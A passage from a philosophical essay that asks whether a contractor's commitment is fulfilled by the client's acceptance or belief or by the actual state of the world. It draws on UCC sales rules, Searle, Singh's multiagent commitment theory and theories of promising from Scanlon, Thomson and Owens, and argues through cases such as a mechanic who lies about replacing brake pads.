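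General Motors' representative declared the work unsatisfactory, and nobody disputed that he had. Under the acceptance criterion, Morin had therefore not fulfilled its commitment. A defender might say instead that work is done when a reasonable client *would* accept it. This gives the right result in the case, but the client's own act then no longer settles anything. A reasonable client would accept the siding because it was sound, matched its description and suited a factory. To decide this, the jurors had to consider the metal, the contract and what the building was for.

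In the Restatement's terms, a satisfaction clause states a *condition*, an event that must normally occur before the client has to pay. A contractor who fails to bring that event about has broken a promise only if they also promised that it would occur. A painter who says "pay me only if you like it" may have promised a portrait and merely gambled on the customer's liking it. In *Gibson*, though, Marston wrote that the contract had not been performed in this respect, so the court seems to have treated Cranage's satisfaction as part of what Gibson undertook. In another contract, the client's satisfaction might be only a condition of payment, and then the rejection of the portrait would leave open whether the painter had done what they promised.

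### Accepting what one did not get

The acceptance criterion does worse with clients who accept work by mistake than with clients who refuse it. If the mechanic in the garage example leaves the old brake pads in and lies about it, the conversation for action still ends successfully. The owner asks for the job, the mechanic promises it and reports it done, and the owner signs, so the record is exactly the same as for an honest brake job.

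Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every American state has adopted, has rules for this situation. It governs sales of goods, so it fits the mechanic's own purchases better than it fits a repair. Suppose the mechanic orders forty sets of pads with a heat-resistant lining. The supplier assures the mechanic that the lining is the right one, and the mechanic glances at the boxes and signs for them. Some weeks later a pad crumbles, and all forty sets turn out to have a cheaper lining that looks the same.

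Under section 2-606, a buyer accepts goods by telling the seller, after a reasonable chance to inspect them, that they conform to the contract or that the buyer will keep them even though they don't. A buyer also accepts by failing to reject the goods in time, or by treating them as the buyer's own. The mechanic has therefore accepted the pads.

Under Section 2-607, a buyer who accepts goods must pay the contract price, can no longer reject them, and has to prove any defect in dispute. But acceptance does not by itself take away the buyer's other remedies. The buyer can keep the goods and claim damages if they notify the seller within a reasonable time after they discovered the defect or should have discovered it.

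The buyer can sometimes go further and undo the acceptance. Section 2-608, in the version on the New York State Senate's *Revocation of Acceptance in Whole or in Part*, allows this if a defect substantially impairs the value of the goods to this buyer and one of two other conditions is met. Either the buyer knew of the defect but reasonably assumed that the seller would fix it, and the seller has not, or the buyer had not discovered the defect and accepted because it was hard to discover beforehand or because of the seller's assurances. The mechanic meets the second condition on both grounds. The mechanic must act within a reasonable time of when they discovered the defect or should have, and before the pads change substantially for any reason other than their own defects. The revocation takes effect when the mechanic notifies the supplier, and it gives the mechanic the same rights as if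 they had rejected the pads at the start.

These rules would make little sense if acceptance fulfilled the contract. Section 2-606 expressly allows buyers to accept goods while saying they are not what they ordered, and such a buyer may still have a claim for damages. In that case the seller has not fulfilled the contract, even though the buyer has accepted the delivery.

To revoke the acceptance, the mechanic needs a ground, namely that the supplier has not delivered the pads they agreed on. A defender might say that the contract is fulfilled as long as the acceptance stands, and stops being fulfilled when the buyer revokes it. But then the supplier has fulfilled the contract until the revocation takes effect, so the mechanic has no ground for revoking.

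A more promising repair is to count only *informed* acceptance, given by a client who knows the relevant facts. This handles the lying mechanic, because the owner who signed did not know about the old pads. But the relevant facts are whether the pads are new and properly fitted, which are the same facts an objective test would use. The two tests give different results only when an informed client accepts something other than what the contractor promised, or refuses exactly that. Courts treat such a refusal as bad faith and won't let the client profit from it. When an informed client accepts less than the full job, it is more natural to say that the client has released the contractor from the rest.

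### Release

A client who lets a contractor off releases them from the commitment without its being fulfilled, as when an owner cancels a job and the mechanic no longer has to do it. Winograd also distinguishes release from fulfilment, using separate end states for conversations in which somebody backs out.

A client can also give up one right and keep another. Open Casebook's *Breach* reproduces an example from the Restatement in which a landlord must clear some property from the premises, and the tenant need not pay rent until it is gone. When most of it is gone, the tenant offers to pay anyway. The tenant now owes the rent, but the landlord still has to remove the rest, and failing to do so is a breach. An owner who pays the garage early, or signs to get the car back before closing time, may likewise have given up only the right to withhold payment.

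Deceit makes this harder. Suppose first that a mechanic falsely says the new pads are in, and the owner signs "work complete, nothing further owed". The mechanic might argue that "nothing further owed" is a release, whatever is on the car, but the owner believed the job was done and did not mean to excuse the mechanic from doing it. LexisNexis' *Excuses for Nonperformance* defines a waiver, the legal term for giving up a right of this sort, as "the intentional relinquishment of a known right", and the owner did not know they still had a right to give up.

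Now suppose the mechanic says, falsely, that nobody makes pads for this model any more, and the owner replies, "Never mind, then, leave it." This time the owner does mean to release the mechanic and knows what they are giving up. It still seems wrong to say that the mechanic is free of the commitment. The power to release belongs to the client because the commitment is for the client's benefit. If contractors could obtain a release by lying, they would in practice hold that power themselves. Contract law generally reaches a similar result by treating an agreement obtained by fraud as voidable, which means the deceived party can cancel it on finding out. Until then the release is formally in force, and the owner may never discover the lie.

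A release can be valid even if it is based on a false belief. If the owner calls off the job because they misremember the date of a holiday, and the mechanic gives the slot to someone else, the mechanic has done nothing wrong and can rely on what the owner said. The case is harder if the owner calls off the job because the mechanic misread a catalogue and sincerely reported that the pads were unavailable. The release then rests on the mechanic's mistake, though the mechanic has not cheated anyone. Probably the mechanic may stop work for now, but must ring the owner if the right page turns up.

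## The view that the facts settle it

An owner who wants to undo a mistaken acceptance has to point to the condition of the brake pads. Under the objective criterion, whether the task is fulfilled depends on that condition, regardless of what the owner believes or has signed. Most people would probably judge the case this way before hearing any theory, but theories of promising and commitment help to show what the criterion requires and where it faces difficulties.

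### Two shopping lists

In *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, the philosopher Searle borrows an example from Elizabeth Anscombe. A man goes round a supermarket with a list from his wife that reads "beans, butter, bacon, and bread". A detective follows him and writes down everything he takes. When they leave, the two lists are identical, but the shopper is supposed to make his purchases match his list, while the detective is supposed to make his list match the purchases. Suppose both lists say "bacon" but the man has bought pork chops. The detective can correct his mistake by crossing out "bacon" and writing "pork chops", but the shopper can't correct his by changing the list.

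Searle calls this a difference in *direction of fit*. Statements and reports, like the detective's list, are supposed to match the world, while requests and promises, like the shopper's list, are supposed to get the world to match them. A brake job involves both. If the old pads are still on the car, the mechanic's promise is unfulfilled and the report that the job is done is false. The mechanic can correct the report with another phone call, but can fulfil the promise only by fitting the new pads.

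A promise's *condition of satisfaction* is what would have to be true for the match to hold. *The Basic Structure of Intentionality, Action & Meaning*, a set of University of Western Ontario course notes on Searle, states that a belief is satisfied if and only if it is true, a desire if and only if it is fulfilled, and an intention if and only if the person carries it out. Promises and orders belong with desires and intentions. The mechanic's promise is satisfied when the car has its new pads, whatever the owner thinks of the car.

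Searle also holds that the point of a promise is to undertake an obligation to do something, and that a promise is not by definition an attempt to produce some effect in the hearer. People often promise to reassure, but a mechanic who promises new brake pads to an owner too anxious to be reassured has still made a promise, and knows what would count as keeping it.

### Promises kept by accident

A desire can be satisfied in any number of ways. Zaibert (2003), in *Collective Intentions and Collective Intentionality*, illustrates Searle's view with the wish to have one's house painted, which is satisfied whoever does the painting. Kissine makes the same point about wanting a glass of water. Searle thinks the conditions for satisfying an intention are stricter. My intention to raise my arm is satisfied only if that intention causes me to raise it. The intention's condition of satisfaction therefore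 refers to the intention itself.

This seems to carry over to promises. Searle holds that a promise expresses an intention, and according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Searle, John (1932–)* (1998), his theory derives the conditions of satisfaction of speech acts from those of the corresponding mental states. The mechanic would then have kept the promise only by fitting the pads because of it.

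Suppose again that there are two silver hatchbacks in the yard. The mechanic has forgotten the owner's request and means to put new brake pads on the other car, but picks up the wrong keys and fits the pads, properly, to the owner's car. The promise played no part, so on the stricter condition the mechanic has not kept it. Yet the owner has nothing to complain about, and if the mechanic discovers the mix-up, the mechanic plainly does not still owe the owner a brake job.

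So the extra condition looks too strong for fulfilment, even if it is right for intentions. Whether I carried out my intention is a question about me, but a promise creates an obligation to someone else, who usually cares more about what gets done than about why. How the result came about does matter for credit, since an owner who learned about the keys would have less reason to trust the garage next time. Sometimes the motive is also part of what a person promises. If a son promises to visit his mother for her own sake but comes only to collect his skis, he hasn't kept his promise.

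The condition is also hard to state. Zaibert discusses cases, due to Chisholm and Davidson, in which someone intends to kill a person and then kills that person by accident. To exclude them, Searle has to say that the intention must cause the result in the appropriate way, but it is not easy to say which way is appropriate. Promises have the same problem. If the mechanic does remember the promise, but misremembers which hatchback is the owner's and then picks up the wrong keys, the two mistakes could cancel out. The promise would have caused the work, but the right car would have got the pads only by luck. It isn't obvious whether this would meet Searle's condition, and the owner doesn't need to know whether it does.

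A weaker requirement is that the contractor must personally bring about the result. It explains why people hesitate to say that the mechanic has done the job when the owner's brother fitted the pads. It applies if the mechanic undertook to fit the pads, but not if the mechanic undertook only to see that the car had them. Both this requirement and Searle's stronger one concern what happened to the car, who did it and why, and neither makes the owner's belief a condition of success.

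### A purchase from offer to delivery

Computer scientists came to the objective criterion by a different route. When programs built by different firms trade with one another, nobody can inspect them all to see what they "believe" or "intend", so the firms need a test of compliance that does not depend on these states. Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, offers one based on *social commitments*, which hold between two parties. He contrasts them with the older notion in artificial intelligence, an agent's psychological commitment to its own plans.

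A social commitment has a *debtor*, who is committed, and a *creditor*, to whom the debtor is committed. These are the contractor and the client. It also has a context, such as the marketplace eBay, which supplies the rules and can settle disputes. In Singh, in *Commitments in multiagent systems*, a later essay, commitments are conditional by default. Leaving out the context, one can write them as

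C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent).

The debtor is committed to the creditor to bring about the consequent if the antecedent holds, so the consequent is the goal condition. Singh insists on evaluating it by the state of the world, not by what is in anyone's mind, unless the condition itself is about someone's mind. For example, a commitment to turn the sky green is different from a commitment to make it look green to the creditor, which tinted glasses might fulfill.

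Kafalı and Torroni (2018), in *COMODO*, add deadlines, and use Amazon's next-day delivery as an example. Counting hours from midnight, and supposing that the item is a cello string, the commitment is roughly

C(Amazon, customer, a Prime customer pays by hour 12, the string arrives between hours 12 and 36).

Amazon creates the commitment by making the offer. If the customer hasn't paid by noon, the offer expires and Amazon owes nothing. Singh holds that the debtor's statement is enough to create a commitment, given the right conventions. The psychologist Cristiano Castelfranchi has long disagreed with him and thinks the creditor must accept a commitment before it exists. Singh replies that a customer can say nothing about an offer and then pay, so the offer must have been valid all along.

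Suppose the customer pays at ten. The antecedent is now true, which *detaches* the commitment, so Amazon owes the delivery unconditionally. This step also depends on the facts. If the card payment failed, Amazon does not yet owe the delivery, even if the customer sincerely believes they have paid.

If the string arrives at hour 30, its arrival *discharges* the commitment. If hour 36 passes without it, Amazon has *violated* the commitment. Singh does not generally require payment to come before delivery, so a trusting shop could discharge its commitment before the customer pays.

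The commitment can also end without delivery. Amazon can *cancel* it. Singh lets debtors cancel at will, but the context, such as eBay, may penalise them. He thinks eBay might excuse a merchant who refunds the money after a tsunami destroys the factory, and punish one who cancels because the price has gone up. The customer can *release* Amazon by telling it that it no longer has to deliver, which counts as neither success nor failure. The customer may also be able to *assign* the commitment to a friend, who then becomes the creditor.

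Amazon will probably *delegate* the delivery. In Singh's version of delegation, a new debtor replaces the old one. Kafalı and Torroni also describe a more familiar arrangement, in which Amazon stays committed to the customer while the courier UPS makes a separate commitment to Amazon. In their example, UPS commits to deliver between hours 31 and 45. A string that arrives at hour 33 discharges both commitments. If it arrives at hour 40, UPS has met its commitment but Amazon, whose deadline is earlier, has not. Anyone who knows the arrival time can work out both verdicts.

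Suppose the driver leaves the parcel at the wrong house by mistake and, at hour 30, scans it as delivered. The tracking page shows a delivery, and the customer, who is away, believes it, as do Amazon and UPS. On Singh's definition, Amazon has not discharged its commitment and violates it at hour 36, even though nobody involved knows anything is wrong.

People can generally create, cancel, release, delegate or assign a commitment by saying the right thing in the right circumstances, but Singh points out that a debtor cannot always discharge one just by saying so. The exception is a commitment to say something, such as a registrar's agreement to pronounce a couple married, which the registrar keeps by pronouncing them married.

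The driver's scan still has consequences. Singh distinguishes *practical* commitments, about what the debtor will bring about, from *dialectical* ones, about what the debtor claims to be true. A completion report such as the scan creates a dialectical commitment, so if the report is false, the contractor is answerable for the claim as well as for the missing parcel.

### Bianca's camera

Other researchers had tried to define commitments between agents in terms of shared mental states, as Levesque and colleagues do with joint persistent goals. Singh argues that commitments are not mutual beliefs, using a story in which Bianca offers to sell Alessia a camera.

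Suppose Bianca made the offer only to stop Alessia from accepting somebody else's, and Alessia has guessed this. Alessia then doesn't believe that Bianca expects to supply the camera, so they have no mutual belief that Bianca will supply it. Bianca is still committed, and Alessia could file a complaint if the camera never came. The commitment doesn't depend on a mutual belief that Bianca made an *offer* either. If Bianca has forgotten the offer by Thursday, that mutual belief is gone, but she still owes Alessia the camera if Alessia pays.

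Mutual belief is also fragile, because it requires an endless series of beliefs about beliefs. If Alessia comes to suspect that the series fails at the hundredth step, the mutual belief ends, but Bianca still owes her the camera. Requiring only two or three layers would be more sensible, since people don't have beliefs with a hundred, but a lapse of memory on either side would still end the mutual belief. If Alessia forgets that she is owed a camera, Bianca still owes it to her.

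It is also hard to see how Bianca and Alessia could come to have a mutual belief by email, even though people sell cameras that way every day. Bianca emails her offer and doesn't know whether Alessia has seen it. Alessia replies, but doesn't know whether the reply has arrived. Bianca acknowledges the reply, but doesn't know whether Alessia has received the acknowledgment. However many messages they exchange, the sender of the last one remains unsure. Singh relies here on a result from distributed computing that when messages are asynchronous, so that senders can't count on when they will arrive, agents can mutually believe only what was true from the start.

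According to Singh, researchers in artificial intelligence avoided this problem by assuming that a single unacknowledged message produces mutual belief. He accepts this as a convention but thinks it would be more honest to say that the message creates a commitment. This third argument is decisive only against mutual belief in the strict sense. Two people talking face to face may well achieve that, and email may be enough for a weaker kind of shared confidence, but even the weaker kind would have to persist after Bianca forgets.

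All three arguments are about whether a commitment exists. Someone could accept them and still hold that Alessia's belief decides whether Bianca has fulfilled it, though it would be odd to hold both views. If Bianca still owes the camera after Alessia stops believing that she does, it is hard to see how Bianca could fulfill the commitment by making Alessia falsely believe that the camera has arrived.

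Singh's example of a missed lift is more directly about fulfilment. A trustworthy friend promises to drive him to the airport but does not come at the agreed time. The friend may be excused if he forgot or had an emergency, but he has still violated the commitment, and Singh can tell this without knowing what the friend believed or wanted. An enquiry into the friend's state of mind would have to start from the fact that he did not come.

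### The overbooked aeroplane

An airline sells 120 tickets for a plane with 100 seats. Singh argues that the airline is committed to every ticketed passenger, although it clearly cannot have the goal of getting all 120 on board. He sets aside the difference between goals and intentions, but the argument works for intentions too if, as Zaibert says, people can intend only what they think they can accomplish. The airline expects some passengers to miss the flight, and it need not be deceiving anyone, since it may have good evidence that no more than 100 will come. If more do, it compensates those it leaves behind and still profits from overbooking on average.

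The airline could say that it intends to board everyone who turns up and expects to have room. That intention is consistent as long as the expectation lasts, so the example is more convincing once 105 people are standing at the gate. The airline owes each of them a seat and can no longer intend to seat them all. Whatever it intends, at least five will stay behind, and it will have broken its commitment to them. If the tickets promised a seat *or* compensation, the airline can still fulfil the commitment by paying. On a day when only 97 people come and all of them fly, it has fulfilled its commitment to each of them, although it sold more seats than it had.

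### Whether commitments only express states of mind

Longin and Nguyen think this approach starts in the wrong place and should begin with what people believe and want. In their view, observable social concepts, such as commitments and obligations, are "nothing else than public expression of internal states of affairs".

They are right that commitments would not exist without minds. The words "I'll fit the pads on Thursday" bind a mechanic only because people understand them in a certain way. Singh's own examples depend on this. A merchant who quotes a price to a customer may well be offering to sell, while a broker who quotes a share price to a trader is only reporting the last known trade, because people in the two businesses take a quote to mean different things.

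It is harder to show that a particular commitment consists in a particular person's state of mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* considers someone who promises to meet a friend for lunch without intending to go. The promise is insincere but still a promise. Searle says that such a speaker *expresses* an intention without having one. Longin and Nguyen allow for this by calling the promise defective, but a defective promise still binds the speaker. A mechanic who never meant to fit the new pads owes them to the owner just as an honest one does, even though the mechanic has no intention for the commitment to consist in.

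Searle's distinction between two senses of "subjective" helps with the general worry. According to the University of Western Ontario notes, he thinks people confuse the two. In the first sense, pains and itches are subjective, unlike mountains, because they exist only if somebody feels them. The second sense applies to statements. "Rembrandt was the greatest painter ever to live in Amsterdam" is subjective, while "Rembrandt never left the Netherlands" is objective. Statements about something subjective in the first sense can still be objective in the second. For example, the French word "rouge" means red only because of the attitudes of French speakers, yet a learner who thinks it means green is mistaken.

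Commitments seem to be like that. The mechanic's commitment exists because people have a practice of giving their word, and that practice depends on what goes on in their minds. It doesn't follow that the owner's thoughts determine whether the mechanic has kept the commitment, any more than the learner's thoughts determine what "rouge" means.

### A fact nobody can find out

Singh's own reasoning raises a more serious objection. He rejects definitions based on beliefs partly because outsiders cannot observe them. This is persuasive in the airport case, because anyone at the kerb can see that the friend isn't there. But many goal conditions are as hard to observe as beliefs. In a passage about what not to write into a commitment, Singh himself asks how anyone would know whether a merchant who promised the oldest cello string in its inventory had supplied it. Brake pads are easier to check,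 but most owners never take a wheel off. Two people arguing over a bill cannot settle it by appealing to a fact that neither can discover, so the objective criterion may seem useless in the disputes where they need it.

The answer is to separate the standard from people's judgements about whether it has been met. Whether the merchant has kept its word depends on the age of the string. A customer has to judge that from the date on the packet, the merchant's records or the merchant's say-so, and may be wrong. The same is true of the statement about Rembrandt. Historians rely on surviving documents, and if they found a letter he had plainly written in London, they would conclude that they had been mistaken about him.

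A standard of this kind is useful even to people who can't apply it with certainty. The contractor can use it to decide what to do, and is often the only person who can easily check whether it has been met. The client can use it to decide which evidence is relevant. For example, an invoice for new brake pads is evidence that they were fitted only because garages that issue such invoices have usually fitted them.

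It is also needed for asking how good a check is. An owner deciding whether to trust an inspector wants to know how often the inspector passes cars that still have their old pads, and how often the inspector fails cars with new ones. If the inspector's verdict *made* the job done or not done, both figures would be zero for every inspector, even one who never looked at the cars. The owner's own error rates would likewise be zero if the owner's judgement made the job done or not done.

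The main problem with the belief criterion is that a contractor can meet it by lying, not that beliefs are hard to observe. The age of a string may be just as hard to observe, but a merchant cannot change it by lying about it.

None of this lets the customer find out how old the string is. If they disagree about it, somebody will have to settle the dispute on poor evidence and may get it wrong. Singh advises leaving such conditions out. The merchant should commit to supplying a D string made by Larsen, which the customer can check by looking, and not say how it will choose one from the shelf. That suits most customers, but one who wants the oldest string in the shop will still have to ask for it and take the merchant's word.

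## Whether the client is owed the deed or the assurance

A customer who asks for the oldest string in the shop, gets a newer one and believes the merchant's claim that it is the oldest may play it happily for years. Under the objective criterion, the merchant has not fulfilled the commitment, but it is less clear what the customer has lost. If people accept promises to have settled expectations, the customer has one that will never be upset. But if the promise gave the customer a right to the oldest string, the merchant has wronged them, even if they never suspect it.

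The string is a slightly awkward example because the customer paid for it, so a favour is a clearer one. A man who has emigrated asks his cousin to put flowers on his mother's grave every spring. She promises to but never does, and writes each year to tell him how lovely they looked. He dies without finding out, after thirty years of comfort from her letters.

### Principle F

If any theory of promising supports the belief criterion, it should be one that bases promises on assurance. The best known is in T. M. Scanlon's 1998 book *What We Owe to Each Other*. Its central rule, Principle F (for fidelity), has six conditions, which Owens (2006), in *A simple theory of promising*, quotes in full. In the terms used here, they are:

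1. The contractor deliberately leads the client to expect that the contractor will do a certain thing, unless the client agrees to its not being done.
2. The contractor knows that the client wants to be assured of this.
3. The contractor is trying to give that assurance, and has good reason to think the attempt has worked.
4. The client knows that the contractor has these beliefs and intentions.
5. The contractor intends the client to know this, and knows that the client does.
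6. The client knows that the contractor has this further knowledge and intention.

If all six conditions hold and there is no special justification for an exception, the contractor must do the thing unless the client consents to leaving it undone.

All six conditions concern the giving of the promise. Afterwards, they require the cousin to take flowers to the grave, not to keep the emigrant thinking she has. Her letters don't count as getting his consent either, because he thinks the flowers are there and so hasn't agreed to do without them. Scanlon's theory starts from the client's expectations, but it does not lead to the belief criterion, because the expectation helps to create a duty that the cousin can discharge only by taking the flowers.

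One of Scanlon's examples helps explain why he asks for so much. A man gets a friend to promise not to tell his new colleagues about an embarrassing incident in his past. Shiffrin (2007), in *Promising, Intimate Relationships, and Conventionalism*, calls them Harold and Hedda. Harold would do nothing differently if Hedda had not promised, so the point of the promise can't be to protect plans he has built on it. Scanlon has other principles for people who mislead others about what they will do. *Criticism of Hume on Promises* (2023), a set of Pomona College course notes, explains that those principles let a person give a warning or compensate the other for losses, instead of doing what they led the other to expect. Neither would help Harold much, because he has no losses to compensate and a warning would only tell him that he is about to be embarrassed.

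Scanlon tests a moral principle by asking whether anyone could reasonably reject it as a basis for general agreement. According to *Promising by Normative Assurance* (Passi, 2023), Scanlon thinks clients have no reason to reject Principle F because it secures what promises are for, which is the assurance *being fulfilled*. Contractors have no reason to reject it either, since they benefit from being able to give such assurances.

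A weaker rule would require Hedda either to keep the secret or to make sure that Harold never learns she has told it. If Harold knew that this was the rule, her promise would give him no reason to think his secret was safe, only that he wouldn't hear about it if it got out. So even a client who wanted only peace of mind from a promise would do better under a rule that requires the deed. This argument supports having that rule, but it doesn't yet show that the emigrant lost anything when his cousin broke the rule.

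Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace argue that resting the duty on the client's expectation makes Scanlon's account circular. Passi illustrates the problem with someone who promises to sell you a horse. If the seller needs the money and has already turned down five other buyers, you have grounds for expecting the sale regardless of the promise. Without such grounds, you expect the sale only because the promise binds the seller. But under Principle F, the promise binds the seller only if you expect the sale.

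Kolodny and Wallace avoid the circularity by adding a prior duty not to take unfair advantage of the social practice of promising, which gives you a reason to expect the sale. Encarnacion (2024), in *Reviving the Assurance Conception of Promising*, defends Scanlon against the charge of circularity. Whoever is right, the charge counts against the belief criterion. Clients often expect the deed only because they think the contractor has to do it, so if contractors only had to keep their clients confident, the clients would often have no reason to expect the deed.

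### A claim to the truth of what was said

Judith Jarvis Thomson (1990) treats promising as one way of giving your word. On her account, Y gives X their word that a proposition is true if and only if Y asserts it to X, Y thereby invites X to rely on its truth, and X receives and accepts the invitation. She calls this last step *uptake*. When two people strolling through a park remark that the gardeners mow the lawn once a week, they may not be inviting anyone to rely on it. And someone who announces their bedtime in a newspaper has not given their word to everyone in Boston, because most people there will take no notice.

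A promise is the special case of giving one's word in which the speaker says that they will do something, refrain from something or be in a certain state, and the hearer wants this to be true. But Thomson thinks that whenever Y gives X their word that a proposition is true, whether or not it is a promise, X acquires a claim against Y *to the proposition's being true*.

Thomson means this literally. A father tells the dentist that his son Charlie will be there at four. He forgets about it, but Charlie turns up by himself. The dentist may think badly of the father, but the father has infringed no claim, because what he gave his word about was true. In another example, an editor promises to meet an author outside the drugstore at seven to collect a manuscript, intending not to go. He later forgets about the promise, goes out for cigarettes, and happens to be standing there at seven. Many people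 would say that he did not really keep his promise. Thomson leaves that open, but she insists that the author cannot complain that a claim has been infringed. The same reasoning applies to the mechanic who picked up the wrong keys and so put new pads on the right car.

By the same reasoning, if the cousin does not lay flowers each spring, she infringes the emigrant's claim to its being true that she does, even if he believes she does. On this account, she also gives her word about the past in her letters. If she had written nothing, she would have infringed only the claim that came from the promise, but each letter gives him another claim that she infringes.

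Thomson's view is most surprising when nobody can make the proposition true. Suppose you are hurrying for the 10:30 train and ask her the time. She looks at her watch and says it is ten o'clock, so you slow down. Then she sees from the town clock that it is 10:23. She must take reasonable steps to warn you, such as shouting or running after you, though not if you are a block away and she has a sprained ankle. Thomson rejects the alternative view that you only ever had a claim to a warning and, in some cases, to compensation, because she thinks it would complicate the theory for no good reason.

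### Predictions and promises

Owens thinks making a promise differs from giving information, because a prediction does not bind the speaker as tightly as a promise, even when it gives as much information. This counts against the assumption, which he attributes to most philosophers, that promises serve an *information interest*, our interest in knowing what other people will do.

Suppose you are filling a coach for Saturday's anti-war demonstration and want to know whether to keep a seat for a friend. On Friday the friend says they haven't decided, because Saturday's newspapers could change their mind about the war. They think that is unlikely, so they predict they will come and say it would be reasonable to keep the seat. According to Owens, the friend now has a duty not to mislead you deliberately, to have reasonable grounds for the prediction, and to warn you if it is going to turn out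 false. If Saturday's paper convinces the friend that the war is justified, they need only phone you, whereas a phone call, however early, would not have fulfilled a promise to come.

Owens challenges the idea that a promise simply gives you more certainty with a case in which it gives less. You will enjoy a party only if a certain person stays away. That person tells you, with regret, that a vaccine will keep them in bed for the next 48 hours. This is more reassuring than hearing that they have decided not to go, since people change their minds. But if the doctor's prediction was wrong and they feel fine, they are free to go to the party, perhaps after warning you. If they had promised to stay away, they would still have to do so.

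A defender of the information interest could argue that people would tell us less if they had to make all their predictions come true. Owens agrees that this would explain why predictions don't bind, but says it ought to free promisors too, since it is no harder for the friend to carry out a predicted decision to join the march than one already made. He also notes that people can choose to give the information without the promise, as when someone says, "I've decided to go, so do plan on it, but I'm not promising." The listener then has the same information but no right to insist that the speaker go.

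Thomson could answer that the friend on Friday asserted only that they would *probably* come, which was true. The party case is harder for her, because the person flatly told you that they would be in bed and you relied on it. On her account, you have a claim to this being true, and the person infringes that claim by going to the party, even after a warning. Owens's verdict seems closer to what most people would say. But Thomson and Owens would both say that the cousin owes the emigrant flowers, because she promised them.

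In any case, only correct information serves the information interest. If the mechanic has not fitted the new brake pads, a contractor who owed the owner only information would have to tell the owner that. A false report of success leaves the owner worse informed than no report at all. So even the theory that Owens rejects does not support the belief criterion.

Owens instead proposes an *authority interest*. If you promise me a lift home, it is up to me whether you have to drive me. I can insist for a good reason or a bad one, or let you off. Owens claims that people often want this right for its own sake, and that promising exists because it serves this interest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) groups his account with other "normative power" theories, on which people bind themselves directly by promising, rather than through the expectations they raise.

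A promise can even give the client more authority but less assurance. Suppose a driver is happy to give you a lift but hates being tied down, and might resent a promise enough to break it at the first small obstacle. If you mainly want to get home, you would do better to accept the driver's stated intention. Insisting on a promise would give you more authority over the driver but less chance of a lift. Owens uses this case against Scanlon, who thinks the words "I promise" add to the duty by strengthening the client's expectation.

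On this view, the lying mechanic has made a decision that belonged to the owner. The owner could have insisted on the new pads or released the mechanic from fitting them, but cannot sensibly do either while believing they are already on the car. Owens stresses that the interest is in having authority, not in actually controlling what happens, so the owner's ignorance cancels neither the owner's right nor the mechanic's duty.

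Owens allows that a person can respect someone's authority and still fail to do as they promised, for example when a promised lift turns out to be impossible. The honest mechanic who fits the pads to the wrong silver hatchback has probably not disregarded the owner's authority. But the owner could still require the mechanic to fit the pads to the right car, and would if they knew about the mistake, so it is natural to say that the mechanic is blameless but the job is not done.

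An obvious objection is that car owners want working brakes, and few of them want authority over a mechanic. Liberman (2020), in *The Mental States First Theory of Promising*, cites Thomas Pink for the similar point that clients generally care whether the contractor will act, not whether the contractor is obligated to. Owens can accept this about most clients, since he claims only to explain why the practice exists and says that people use it for many other purposes. That seems fair, but it means that the authority interest may not be what a particular client has at stake.

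### The dying and the disbelieving

People who promise something to a dying person usually think they must still do it after the person dies, even if it is a burden. Suppose the emigrant's mother had asked for the flowers herself on her last afternoon and died reassured. She would have expected them for the rest of her life, so if the duty were only to keep her assured, it would have ended when she died, and the family could then have cancelled the flowers.

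Principle F does not allow this. All its conditions were met at the bedside, and nobody is left who could consent to going without the flowers. It is harder to say whose interest the duty now serves. Scanlon's account requires that the mother had an interest in the assurance being fulfilled, as well as in having it.

Deathbed promises raise a different problem for Owens. Liberman argues that if a promise transfers authority, somebody has to hold that authority, and the person who held it has died. Owens discusses a related case, in which a smoker asks the town's only tobacconist to promise never to sell him cigarettes again, even if he later tries to release the tobacconist from the promise. Owens says most people would find it hard to tell whether the tobacconist wrongs the smoker by giving in. He thinks his theory explains this difficulty, because it is unclear whether respecting the smoker's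 authority means following what he says now or what he said before. Nobody can release the promisor after a deathbed promise either, yet people seem much less puzzled about what they ought to do.

Thomson can most easily explain how the duty can exist. On her view, for a person to have a claim just is for other people to be under certain constraints in what they may do, and the living can be under constraints that come from the dead. It is harder to explain why such claims seem so strict. She suggests two possible reasons, that things can go worse for people after they have died or that nobody can make amends to them, but leaves the question open.

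The other test case concerns a friend whom Scanlon calls the Profligate Pal. Pal has borrowed money before and not repaid it. He asks for another loan and promises to pay it back. You don't believe him, but you accept the promise because treating it as worthless would humiliate him. Since Pal hasn't led you to expect repayment, he has no duty to repay under Principle F. Scanlon admits that this sounds wrong, and suggests that Pal should repay out of gratitude.

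Shiffrin finds this unconvincing. If the money was a gift, handing it back would be an odd way of showing thanks. The lender might also say outright that he is not a charity and wants Pal to shape up and honour the deal, even if he would not bet on Pal doing so. She also changes the case of Harold and Hedda, making Harold so anxious that he tells Hedda he is sure she will gossip. If Hedda does gossip, she still breaks her promise, even though Harold expected it.

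Her strongest point is that if a promise binds only when the client believes it, people known for breaking their word cannot make binding promises, and so cannot keep one to show that they have changed. Encarnacion also objects that Scanlon's theory wrongly implies that some people cannot bind themselves. It would also be strange to reward unreliability by letting a contractor owe less on the next promise each time they break one.

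Defenders of assurance have tried two repairs. In one, Roth (2016), in *Intention, Expectation, and Promissory Obligation*, proposes that accepting a promise involves *intending* that the other person do what they promised. Some philosophers hold that intending something partly consists in believing it will happen. If so, anyone who genuinely accepts a promise also expects the deed, as Principle F requires. But then the lender who doubts Pal seems not to have genuinely accepted his promise, which is hard to believe when the lender wants the money back and has told him so.

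Passi takes the assurance to be about what the promiser owes. In one example, an unreliable friend called Abe promises to help an artist set up an exhibition. The artist accepts without believing that he will come. Over the next few weeks Abe proves punctual and serious, so the artist starts to count on him and doesn't hire anyone else. Passi thinks that, from the start, Abe owed it to the artist to come. He gave a *normative assurance*, meaning that he led the artist to believe he would wrong them by not coming, whether or not they expected him to. This also fits Pal's case, since the lender can be certain that Pal will owe the money while doubting that he will pay it. On this view, Abe still has to come and Pal still has to pay.

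Thomson's and Owens's accounts can both explain, without changes, why Pal's promise is binding even though the tactful lender doesn't believe it. Thomson says that if you answer a promise with "I don't believe a word you say!", there has been no uptake and you have no claim. But a polite "okay, fine" would be enough, so the tactful lender has a claim to the money. For Owens, the lender has the right to demand it. If the promise bound Pal even though the lender didn't believe Pal would pay, it is hard to see how the lender's believing that Pal had paid could be enough to fulfil it.

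### A breach the client never discovers

All these theories imply that the cousin wronged the emigrant. Someone might still ask how this harmed him, since he wanted to think of flowers on his mother's grave and was able to do so for thirty years.

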